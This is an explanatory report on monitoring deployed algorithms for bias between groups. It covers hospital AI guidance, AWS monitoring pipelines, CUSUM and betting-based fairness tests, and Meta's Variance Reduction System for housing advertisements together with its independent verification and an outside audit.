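The tools are changing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, and 69% used predictive AI. The most common use of generative AI was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes. The study measured adoption, not how many hospitals test this software for bias. The methods in this section would need adapting to test it. A hospital could run a note-writing tool silently, but no event 30 days later would show whether it left out more of what patients with strong accents said. Someone would have to compare the notes with the recordings.

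### American guidance on local checks

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued voluntary guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, hospitals should validate a tool before using it and then monitor it for drift in proportion to its risk. They should also try to get the vendor's help to test or tune it on a sample that resembles their own patients.

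The guidance relies heavily on hospitals to question vendors when buying a tool. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should ask vendors how they validated the tool, whether they can validate it locally and how they evaluated relevant biases. Each hospital should also name the people responsible for monitoring. It can build its own monitoring system or pay the vendor to monitor the tool, which is convenient but means the vendor is checking its own product.

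In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification for responsible AI use, with standards for reducing bias and monitoring performance. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it. The certificate covers an organisation's procedures and does not validate individual AI products (24x7, *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*). It therefore doesn't show that a particular model at a certified hospital works equally well for every group.

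Federal policy may make the buyer's questions harder to answer. Under existing rules, developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified patient-record software must provide model cards, which give detailed information about the tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would revise this requirement, and ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the government's summary, confirms that the rule would eliminate model cards. The government aims to reduce costs for developers and providers. Of the hospitals that use predictive AI, 80% get at least some of it from the company that supplies their patient-record software. Without model cards, they would have to secure the same information by contract, and an independent rural hospital has far less bargaining power than a large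 hospital system.

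## How a monitoring pipeline works

Monitoring a model for bias requires a series of steps, called a pipeline, that measures the gap between groups in the model's predictions and reports it to someone who can act on it. Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has published detailed instructions for one. SageMaker, the AWS service for building and running machine-learning models, has a component called Clarify that measures bias in the models' predictions at regular intervals.

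According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, the same terms apply to Model Monitor, which runs the checks on a schedule. AWS suggests that customers build a replacement from open-source components and calculate the bias measures themselves. Such a replacement has much the same stages as the AWS pipeline.

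| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The system stores each input and prediction with a time and an ID | Some offices' records go missing |
| Group data | The pipeline attaches each person's group | Many people's groups are unknown |
| True outcomes | Staff supply the right answers, matched by ID | Answers arrive late, or only for some cases |
| Window | The pipeline collects the cases from a set period | Small groups have too few cases |
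| Measure | Software calculates the gap and its confidence interval | The chosen measure hides the harm |
| Comparison | Software compares the gap with a limit or a baseline | The baseline was already biased |
| Alert | Software notifies a named person | Frequent false alarms lead people to ignore it |
| Triage | Someone checks whether the gap is real and what caused it | Nobody has the time or the authority |
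| Correction | The team changes the model, the threshold or the procedure | The change widens a gap |
| Re-test | The team compares the old and new versions | The team skips this step |

### Matching predictions with groups and outcomes

Suppose a later version of the hardship-payment tool has passed its acceptance test, and a national agency now uses it. Each week the agency receives 200 urgent applications from people who write English as a first language and 200 from people who write it as a second language. The main measure is still the false negative rate, the share of urgent applications that the tool sends to the slow queue. The agency still tolerates a gap of five percentage points between the two groups.

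The ID matters because true outcomes arrive separately from predictions. For batch processing, AWS lets the customer choose whether to generate IDs, and a customer who leaves them off will struggle to match predictions to outcomes later. AWS's *Ingest Ground Truth labels and merge them with predictions* also requires the customer to supply the outcomes and, when using its own IDs, to make sure that those attached to the outcomes match those attached to the predictions. If one office's system drops the IDs, its cases disappear from the error rates. If that office serves most of the second-language applicants, monitoring could miss bias against them.

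Customers must also specify which groups to compare. The software will compare any two, so the customer has to choose ones that matter. The sample code in AWS's *Create a Bias Drift Baseline*, for example, divides people by how long they have held an account, which is not a protected characteristic.

Missing group data can reverse a result. Suppose the tool misses 20 of the 200 first-language applications (10%) and 34 of the 200 second-language ones (17%). The 60 second-language writers with the weakest English leave the language question blank, and they account for 19 of the 34 misses. If the database treats a blank as "English", the monitor counts 15 misses among 140 second-language writers (11%) and 39 among 260 first-language writers (15%), so first-language writers appear to be worse off. Counting the blanks as a separate group would show that their miss rate is 32%. If nobody records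 the group, an organisation may have to estimate it, as Meta does for race from surnames and places of residence.

Late outcomes cause a different error. Caseworkers open the urgent queue within two days, so they soon find applications that didn't belong there. They open the standard queue after about six weeks, and only then discover the urgent applications that the tool missed. If the agency calculated this week's false negative rate from the outcomes it had by Friday, it would find no misses. AWS files outcomes by the date the customer collected them, which can be long after the prediction, so the agency should group cases by the week of the prediction and wait six weeks before calculating that week's rate. Meanwhile, it can track each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group's applications that reach the urgent queue. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points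 out that selection rates can be calculated without true outcomes.

Caseworkers eventually open every hardship application, so this agency avoids the selective labels problem. Courts deciding on bail face it because they never learn whether the people they detained would have reoffended. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy calculated from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most. A second model can predict the missing outcomes, but if it is less accurate for one group, its errors can create an apparent gap between groups or hide a real one.

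Checking a random sample of the unflagged cases is safer but imprecise. In the tax example, the model did not flag 850 people in group B, and 40 of them had errors in their returns. If the office audited 200 of the 850 at random, it would expect to find about nine faulty returns. It would then estimate a false negative rate of about 40%, but with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 20% to 52%.

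### Windows, limits and baselines

A monitoring window has to be long enough to contain enough cases for a useful estimate of the error rate. With 200 cases and a 10% error rate, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200), or about 4 percentage points. For the gap between two groups of that size, the margin is about 6 points, which is more than the agency's limit. Four-week windows would reduce that to about 3 points but delay the result. The smaller agency in the earlier example, with 2,000 urgent second-language applications a year, would receive about 38 a week. Its margin for that group alone would be more than 9 points.

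Tiny groups can dominate a measure of the largest gap between any two groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested fairness corrections on several public datasets, including the COMPAS records. One model's error rates appeared to differ by 100 percentage points between racial groups, but the test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to 30 percentage points.

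A small group can also make a biased system look fair. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested auditing methods on synthetic medical data in *KAISEN*, and they recommend reporting with each result the smallest gap that the data could reveal. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes a similar limit, below which an auditor can't distinguish bias from noise. Reporting this limit with the agency's weekly figures would show that there could be a gap above five points even when the result is "no significant gap".

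Clarify uses a confidence interval to reduce false alarms. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives an example that compares selection rates over two-day windows and allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points in either direction. Clarify repeatedly draws random samples from the cases in a window, recalculates the gap for each sample, and uses the spread of the results to calculate the interval. It sends an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

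That rule is more lenient than the acceptance test when the interval spans the limit. The hardship tool failed acceptance because the interval for its gap, −0.3 to 6.5 points, extended beyond the five-point limit. The same interval would not trigger an alert under Clarify's rule, because part of it lies within the limit. The rule can also take a long time to detect a real gap when groups are small. If the true miss rates were 10% and 17%, the weekly interval would extend nearly 7 points either side of the measured gap. An alert would then need a measured gap of almost 12 points, which would occur in only about one week in 12.

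The difference between two groups' selection rates can shrink while the ratio stays the same. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found that the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3 over five years, but the overall shortlisting rate also fell. If rates of 20% and 13.5% both fell by four-fifths, to 4% and 2.7%, the difference would shrink by exactly that much, yet the disadvantaged group would still be about a third less likely to make the shortlist. Tracking the ratio as well as the difference would show whether this had happened.

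A poor baseline can let bias go unflagged indefinitely. Under the rule in AWS's *Bias Drift Violations*, the software records a violation only if the measure is further from zero than it was at the start. A model with a baseline of 0.2 could stay at 0.19 for years without a violation. A change from 0.2 to −0.19 would also pass, even though the other group would now be at a disadvantage. Amsterdam's welfare model had this kind of reversal. The agency should compare each result with the limit it set for acceptance, not with the gap at launch, and should flag any change of direction.

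### False alarms from repeated testing

If the agency runs a test at the usual 5% level every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, assuming the weeks are independent. It should expect two or three false alarms a year from one comparison in which no disparity exists, and many more if it monitors ten groups.

The simplest remedy is for the agency to test each week at a level of 0.1% instead of 5%, which would keep the yearly risk at about 5%. But a measured gap would then have to reach about 10 points, instead of 6, to be significant.

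A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, takes a different approach by carrying evidence over from one window to the next:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + gap − k)

The running sum, S, starts at zero. Each week the software adds the part of the gap that exceeds an allowance, k, or subtracts any shortfall, but never lets S fall below zero. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h. Suppose k is 5 points, h is 8 points and the measured gap is 7 points every week. S grows by 2 points each week, reaching 8 in week 4 and 10 in week 5, so the software raises an alarm in week 5. A rule that requires a gap of at least 10 points in a single week would never detect this gap. Since the formula detects gaps in only one direction, the agency needs a second sum with the groups reversed.

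Measurements fluctuate, so a true gap of 7 points will sometimes look like 10. The table gives the approximate average time until an alarm when each group has 200 or 1,800 urgent cases a week.

| True gap | CUSUM, 200 cases | 10-point rule, 200 cases | CUSUM, 1,800 cases | 10-point rule, 1,800 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 180 weeks | 100 weeks | practically never | practically never |
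| 5 points | 15 weeks | 21 weeks | 84 weeks | practically never |
| 7 points | 5 weeks | 6 weeks | 5 weeks | 740 weeks |

With 200 cases, CUSUM detects the 7-point gap only slightly faster than the single-week rule, but it raises fewer alarms about the acceptable 3-point gap. Its advantage is much greater with large groups. The single-week rule detects the 7-point gap only when noise pushes the measured gap up to 10 points, and large groups have little noise.

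Late outcomes delay both rules. If the tool's misses take six weeks to discover, the alarm that would have come in week 5 will come in about week 11. By then, about 150 more second-language applicants will have gone to the slow queue than if the tool had served them as well as everyone else.

Roy and colleagues tested CUSUM on 16 simulated disease models, each with three simulated patient populations. They widened the gap between patients with commercial insurance and those with public insurance or none, then counted how often the monitor detected the change. They used windows of 1,200 patients and set the alarm threshold at different multiples of the gap's normal variation.

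| Alarm threshold | Shifts detected | False alarms | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times normal variation | 41 of 48 | 59 | 1.5 windows |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 27 | 2.5 windows |
| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 11 | 2.9 windows |

At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could therefore get many false alarms or a monitor that misses real changes. Roy and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on data from the hospital's own patients and resetting it when that population changes. Their data are synthetic, so the detection rates may not carry over to real hospitals.

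### Testing fairness by betting

CUSUM can prompt an early investigation, but it always gives a false alarm eventually. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that limits the chance of ever giving one, however often the auditor looks at the results.

Imagine someone who starts with £1 and bets that the hardship tool is biased against second-language writers. Before seeing each pair of urgent applications, one from each group, the bettor chooses a stake, λ. Score a missed application as 1 and any other as 0. After each pair, the bettor's money changes as follows:

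new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (second-language score − first-language score)]

With a stake of 0.5, the money grows by half if the tool misses only the second-language application and halves if it misses only the first-language one. Otherwise it stays the same. If the tool is fair, a gain and a loss are equally likely, and the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the bettor can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the money ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and declare the tool unfair as soon as the money reaches £20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole life of the system.

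If the tool is biased, a sensible bettor gets richer. The method sets each stake automatically from earlier results and can bet in either direction. With miss rates of 10% and 17%, a bettor who already knew the best stake would need about 280 pairs, less than two weeks' cases, and one who had to learn it would need more. The time needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it.

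This version will eventually detect any lasting gap, even one too small to matter, so Chugg and colleagues also give a version that tolerates gaps up to a set size. It splits the starting money between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and the bettor wins only if the gap exceeds the tolerance. Even the ideal bettor would need more than 4,000 pairs, or about 21 weeks, to show that a 7-point gap exceeds the agency's 5-point limit. CUSUM raised the alarm in 5 weeks, but it would also raise one about every 15 weeks if the true gap were exactly at the limit. The agency could sensibly use CUSUM to decide when to investigate, and the betting test when it needs evidence strong enough for a dispute with the vendor.

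The test assumes that the cases are random samples of each group, or that the auditor knows the probability of selecting each case. Random audits at a known rate meet this condition, but audits of whichever files look suspicious generally don't. The test allows the underlying rates to change over time, although it may miss a gap that opens briefly and closes again. An auditor comparing false negative rates still has to wait for the true outcomes.

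Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated conventional tests on data about credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. Uncorrected conventional tests occasionally detected unfairness faster, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. Corrected tests were usually slower than the betting test. In another experiment, which switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, even the corrected tests sometimes exceeded their intended false alarm rate, while the betting test stayed within its limit.

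The bettor's wealth is an example of an e-value, a measure of evidence that stays valid when someone keeps checking it. According to *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on one another. An agency could run ten games for ten groups and raise an alarm when the average wealth reaches £20. However, the wealth in a single group's game might have to reach nearly £200 to trigger the alarm on its own. A bettor who has lost money during a long fair period also has less left to bet when bias appears. Regularly starting new games can help, and *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts in a related monitor for loan-risk models.

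### Monitors that check every decision

Researchers in software verification have developed runtime monitors, small programs that update an estimate of the gap after every decision. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on two standard examples, a bank granting loans and a college admitting students, and each update took less than a millisecond.

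A monitor's intervals can come with one of two kinds of guarantee. A pointwise guarantee means that at any given moment, the interval has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a monitor with this guarantee will almost surely be wrong at some point in an endless run, like the agency's weekly tests. A uniform guarantee means there is a 95% chance that every interval, including all future ones, is right. This makes the intervals wider, but an organisation needs a uniform guarantee if it plans to act the first time an interval crosses its limit.

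The monitors assume that the system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the probability of each event depends only on the current state. In the bank example, the state might be an applicant's group and credit score, and the probability of a loan for that state must stay fixed. If the monitor can't observe the full state, for instance because the bank hides the credit scores, the system must also have run long enough for its overall pattern to settle, and someone must know roughly how quickly it settles.

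The fixed probabilities are a serious limitation, since drift is a major reason to monitor a system. But a monitor that predicts long-run fairness has to make some assumption about change. Cano and colleagues imagine a coin that lands on tails for an unknown number of tosses and then on heads forever. Until it switches, nobody can distinguish it from a coin that always lands on tails.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes runtime monitors easier to write. A user can request an alarm in one line, for example when the difference between two groups' false positive rates exceeds a limit. The rule for checking true positive rates in the COMPAS data shrank from 30 lines to 13. The tool graphs the rates and marks each violation in red.

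They also applied it to moderation decisions by the Google Play app store in December 2025. European law requires very large platforms to report such decisions to a public database, so the researchers didn't need Google's cooperation. Software alone handled more than 90% of decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some languages may have too few fluent moderators, and the weekend pattern fits a staffing explanation. The analysis didn't compare the decisions with correct answers, so it doesn't show which language group received worse ones.

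FairMon's basic rules compare the estimated rates with the limit, without a confidence interval, so a handful of early cases can set off an alarm. Users can reduce this risk by pulling estimates from small samples towards an expected rate, but this can delay the discovery of a real gap if the expected rate is wrong.

### From an alert to a correction

Customers usually have to design their own bias alerts. One of the replacements that AWS recommends sends an alert by default when accuracy falls below 80%, but customers must define their own fairness thresholds. A team that keeps the default settings may therefore learn that the model has become less accurate overall, but not that it has become worse for one group.

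When an alert arrives, the person responsible should first look for a fault in the data, such as more people leaving the language question blank that month or one office no longer sending outcomes. They should then check each group's own miss rate, because the gap can widen when the tool improves for first-language writers and stays the same for everyone else. Caseworkers can then read some of the missed applications and compare them with applications missed before the alert. If the harm is serious, the agency should act while the investigation continues, for example by having caseworkers read every second-language application on arrival.

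Automated diagnosis can misdirect this investigation. Roy and colleagues tested a method that changes inputs suspected of being proxies for group membership and observes how the predictions change. The method identified the cause correctly in all 144 controlled cases when it was given the right inputs. With unrelated inputs, it did not identify the model as the cause in any of the 48 runs where the model was at fault, and in 36 of those runs it reported no material disparity.

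Recalibrating the scores separately for each group may not reduce the error gap either. In the same experiments, it made the predicted risks more accurate in 33 of 48 runs but reduced the error gap in only 19, while setting a separate decision threshold for each group reduced the gap in all 48. This matters for the hospital models that Davis and colleagues updated, because group-by-group recalibration was among the options they did not test.

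Adjusting a model in response to a false alarm may also create a gap between groups where there was hardly any. Narla used group-specific thresholds to equalise selection rates in 21 combinations of model and dataset. The thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had exceeded 20 points, or 13 of 14 when tiny groups were left out. But they widened it in three of the four cases where it had been below 5 points.

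A correction can equalize the rates between groups while making the service worse for everyone. In Narla's data from Lending Club, an online lender, one model predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest. The correction made the rates almost equal, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in each of the four groups, up from under 4%. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of the increase came from a simultaneous change in how the software chose its thresholds. Anyone approving a correction, including an automatic one such as Meta's, should look at each group's rate as well as the gap between groups.

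The corrected model should therefore be re-tested before it goes back into use, and monitoring should restart as soon as it does. Narla ran a CUSUM on the 21 corrected models and simulated a partial return of the original gaps. Nine models triggered an alarm within two steps, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. Another five triggered an alarm seven or eight steps into the simulated relapse, and the other seven never did. One of these reached a gap of about 13 points but didn't stay there long enough to set off the alarm.

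### What practitioners say gets in the way

The workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues drew about 200 outside experts, as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". Measures differ so much between uses that one participant's organisation couldn't build a shared monitoring platform. Another participant called recording the uncertainty of results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". If ignoring uncertainty is common, many organisations are probably making the mistakes with small groups and repeated tests described above.

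Participants also worried about privacy, a particular problem for bias monitoring because the monitoring needs sensitive information about individuals. Information also often fails to pass between companies. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and the customers can't see inside it. Other obstacles included cost, a shortage of qualified staff and competitive pressure to release products quickly. The report doesn't count how many participants held each view, and it focuses on generative AI. Chat systems are also harder to monitor because their replies can't simply be counted as right or wrong.

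Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, none of which is named for fairness or bias. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, and questions about bias could fall into any of them. The questions in the right-hand column are examples for the hardship tool.

| Category | What it monitors | A question about bias that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the tool miss more urgent applications from one group? |
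| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Do outages mostly affect offices that serve one group? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do caseworkers overrule the tool more often for one group? |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Could someone manipulate the tool against one group? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Does the gap breach discrimination law? |
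| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's lives | Do delayed payments push one community further into debt? |

Different departments often handle these categories. Engineers may see the error rates while lawyers handle discrimination complaints, and neither group may realise that the other has evidence of the same problem. An agency that divides the work this way should give one person responsibility for all the evidence about bias, much as CSIRO recommends for acceptance tests.

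## Meta's housing advertisements under continuous monitoring

Most monitoring systems send an alert and leave the correction to people. To settle a lawsuit, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built a system for housing advertisements that corrects the gap automatically while a campaign is running.

The case began in 2018 with a complaint by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing on grounds such as race, sex and disability. The Justice Department sued in June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the federal government's first case about algorithmic bias under the act. The government objected to targeting options based on protected characteristics, and to a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's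 existing customers. It also objected to the delivery algorithms, which decide who in the targeted audience sees an advertisement.

The delivery algorithms are the hardest of these to fix, because they can skew an audience even if the advertiser's targeting is neutral. Meta favours users it expects to respond, and those predictions can differ by race or sex. The Justice Department alleged that Meta intentionally classified users by protected characteristics and that its algorithms affected groups differently. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department says was the maximum under the act. It also stopped using the customer-matching tool for housing and agreed to develop the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

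### Eligible ratio, delivery ratio and variance

The VRS compares the people who see an advertisement with those who could have seen it. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the eligible audience as all users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of this audience, with each user weighted by the number of advertisements they saw. If 1,000 eligible men saw 100 advertisements each and 1,000 eligible women saw 150 each, the eligible ratio for women is 60%.

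The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the housing advertisement itself, where an impression is one display to one user. "Variance" here has a different meaning from the one in statistics:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratios for men and women are (0.5, 0.5) and the delivery ratios are (0.4, 0.6). The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%, so a tenth of all impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. Meta calculates separate variances for sex and estimated race, using four categories for race: white, Hispanic, African American and other.

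This is an outcome gap, so the system needs no ground-truth labels and can measure it within hours.

The measure takes the advertiser's targeting as given. If a landlord targets a mostly white suburb, the eligible audience will be mostly white, and a mostly white delivery will have a variance near zero. Austin (2023), Meta's civil rights lawyer, says in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the company doesn't let housing advertisers target by age, gender or ZIP code. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

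Variance can also be low when a small group is completely excluded. Suppose an eligible audience is 10% Black and 90% white, and white users receive all the impressions. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), again 10%, which is within the looser of the settlement's two limits. Dividing each group's delivery ratio by its eligible ratio would show the exclusion clearly.

### How a measurement changes a bid

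When a user scrolls to a space for an advertisement, Meta holds an auction between the advertisements that could fill it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

Meta usually sets the bid on the advertiser's behalf, within the advertiser's budget, and the VRS multiplies that bid. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of $10, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it loses to an advertisement with a total value of 0.28. With a multiplier of 1.2, its total value rises to 0.29 and it wins.

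Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's own account of the system, describe a repeating cycle:

1. The system counts an advertisement's impressions in batches, by sex and estimated race, and adds random noise to the counts.
2. It compares the delivery ratios with the eligible ratios to find which groups are seeing too little of the advertisement.
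3. Before each auction, a controller receives a summary of the user and the direction of each gap. It decides whether to raise the bid.
4. A separate module sets the size of the multiplier, and the auction goes ahead. The new impressions feed into the next measurement.

Meta trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn rewards. The controller gains a point for each impression for an under-served group and loses a point for each impression for an over-served group. If women are under-served and the next batch contains 30 impressions for women and 20 for men, the reward is 10 points. Separate controllers learn to balance impressions by sex and by race, and a set of rules combines their decisions. The controllers learn from past data and stay fixed while in use.

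The controller receives an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user, but never the user's own sex or race. It has to learn which embeddings tend to go with which group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that, if the system works, this has the same effect as using the demographic variables directly. That seems right about the outcome, but using embeddings instead may matter in law, since the government had accused Meta of classifying users by protected characteristics. Amsterdam had a similar reason for not giving its welfare model a separate threshold for each nationality.

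Because the controller receives only the direction of the gap, it cannot distinguish a gap of one percentage point from a gap of 20. When delivery is close to balanced, noise can reverse the measured direction, and the system may then raise bids for the wrong group until the next measurement. This probably does little harm to a large campaign, which has time to recover.

### Estimating race from surnames and addresses

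Meta can measure sex because many users state it in their profiles, but it doesn't hold their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from the research organisation RAND that combines census data on surnames with data on where people live. In its basic form, the calculation is

probability of a race, given surname and place ∝ share of people with that surname who are of that race × share of that race's population living in that place

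The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to 100%. For example, if 60% of people with a surname are white and 40% are Black, and an area is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white people and 4 in 10,000 of its Black people, the products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The probability that a person with that surname living in that area is Black is 1.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.6), or 73%.

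Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability for that group exceeds 50%, so it would count everyone with this surname in this area as Black, although about 27% of them are white. A higher threshold would make the classifications more accurate but leave more people unclassified.

Such errors can hide a gap. Suppose there are only two groups and the method puts a random 20% of each into the other. Every measured gap shrinks to 60% of its true size, so a true variance of 16% appears as 9.6% and passes the 10% limit. Real errors depend on people's surnames and where they live, so they are not random. Imana and colleagues also warn that ignoring errors in estimated race can lead a company to underestimate disparities.

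The noise in the counts comes from differential privacy, a technique meant to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimated race from the totals. Imana and colleagues question the need for it because BISG is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate.

The noise can be large for a single advertisement. Guidehouse, the company that reviewed the system, had Meta process the same artificial data 30 times (*VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, 2024). One advertisement's measured racial variance ranged from 3.1% to 14.1% across those runs, so it could have passed both limits or failed both. Over 10,000 advertisements, the errors largely cancelled out, and the share that passed rose by only about half a percentage point.

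### The targets and the results

The settlement did not specify how large a gap was permitted. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on this in January 2023, setting targets for "coverage", the share of housing advertisements whose variance is no higher than a given limit. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. For example, the target for racial variance of up to 10% in advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions went from 72.2% to 76.1% and then to 81.0%.

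The table shows the final targets and the results for May to August 2024.

| Measure and limit | Target, 300 impressions or more | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

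Meta met all eight targets. Still, about one in seven of the larger advertisements had a racial variance above 10%, and almost a third had one above 5%.

Small campaigns have lower targets, which is reasonable partly because chance affects their results more. If the eligible audience is half men and half women and delivery is even-handed, an advertisement with 300 independent impressions still has about an 8% chance of a variance above 5%. With 1,000 impressions, the chance is about 0.2%. When the same people see an advertisement repeatedly, the impressions are not independent, and the result is less predictable than these figures suggest.

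The table can't show how much of the coverage is due to the VRS, because it has no figures for similar advertisements delivered without it. If most advertisements would have been balanced by sex anyway, a target of 90% could be easy to meet.

### What the paid reviewer could check

The settlement required an independent reviewer to verify Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, and paid its fees, but the Justice Department had to approve the choice. The reviewer could not already have worked for either side on the matter, and had to disclose any other work for them in the previous five years. These conditions are stricter than letting a vendor check its own product, though what Guidehouse could examine probably matters more than who paid it.

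Guidehouse first invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing advertisements, and had Meta run them through its sampling and its BISG software. It then compared the results with its own calculations. Meta's samples had the same mix of sexes and estimated races as random samples, and Meta's racial totals differed from Guidehouse's by at most 0.02%. This was a useful test of the software because Guidehouse knew the right answers.

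Guidehouse had only totals for the real advertisements. Meta supplied one row per advertisement, with the eligible and actual impressions for each group, and Guidehouse used these to recalculate the variance and coverage. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, which rules out mistakes in the final arithmetic but not in the impression counts, because both calculations used the same counts. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test advertisements and received no information about costs.

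The settlement let the reviewer request any further information it considered necessary to verify compliance, and a court could settle disputes over those requests, but Guidehouse's report treats data on individual users as unavailable. Imana and colleagues say that Meta did not tell the reviewer how strong the privacy noise was, while Guidehouse refers to the January 2023 agreement for the settings.

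One of Guidehouse's standards was too loose for its purpose. Meta estimates the eligible ratio from a daily sample, normally of about 6,000 users, but Guidehouse accepted any sample larger than 385. That number comes from a standard formula for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, and that margin is equal to the stricter limit on variance. With 385 users, an advertisement with a true variance of 8% by sex would have about a 12% chance of measuring 5% or less because of sampling error in the eligible ratio alone. With 6,000 users, the margin is about 1.3 points and the chance is negligible.

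The loose standard made little difference to the results. More than 99.5% of the advertisements had samples above 385 on every day they ran. When Guidehouse assumed that all the under-sampled advertisements had failed, coverage fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Meta excludes impressions from its figures for sex if the user hasn't reported being male or female, and from its figures for race if it can't place the user in an area with at least 100 adults. For 1.7% of advertisements, the impression counts for sex and race differed by more than 20%. Guidehouse again made the worst-case assumption about these advertisements. Together with the same assumption about the under-sampled ones, this lowered racial coverage at the 10% limit from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%.

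If Meta had missed a target, it would have had to explain the likely cause and what it was doing about it, but the miss would not have led directly to a fine. After two consecutive failures, either side could have started a dispute procedure that might end in court.

### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested the VRS without Meta's help, using a paired-advertisement audit that works like the paired applications in an acceptance test. They ran the same advertisement twice, with the same budget and similar audiences. They declared it as housing in only one run, which turned on the VRS, so that the VRS was the main difference between the runs.

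The researchers couldn't use real housing advertisements because Meta requires advertisers to declare them. They chose six others, for a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They took their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race and sex, and each audience had equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an advertisement, but it reports their media market. The researchers drew Black voters from some markets and white voters from others so they could infer viewers' race from their market.

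Six advertisements, three audiences and separate tests for race and sex made 36 pairs. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions.

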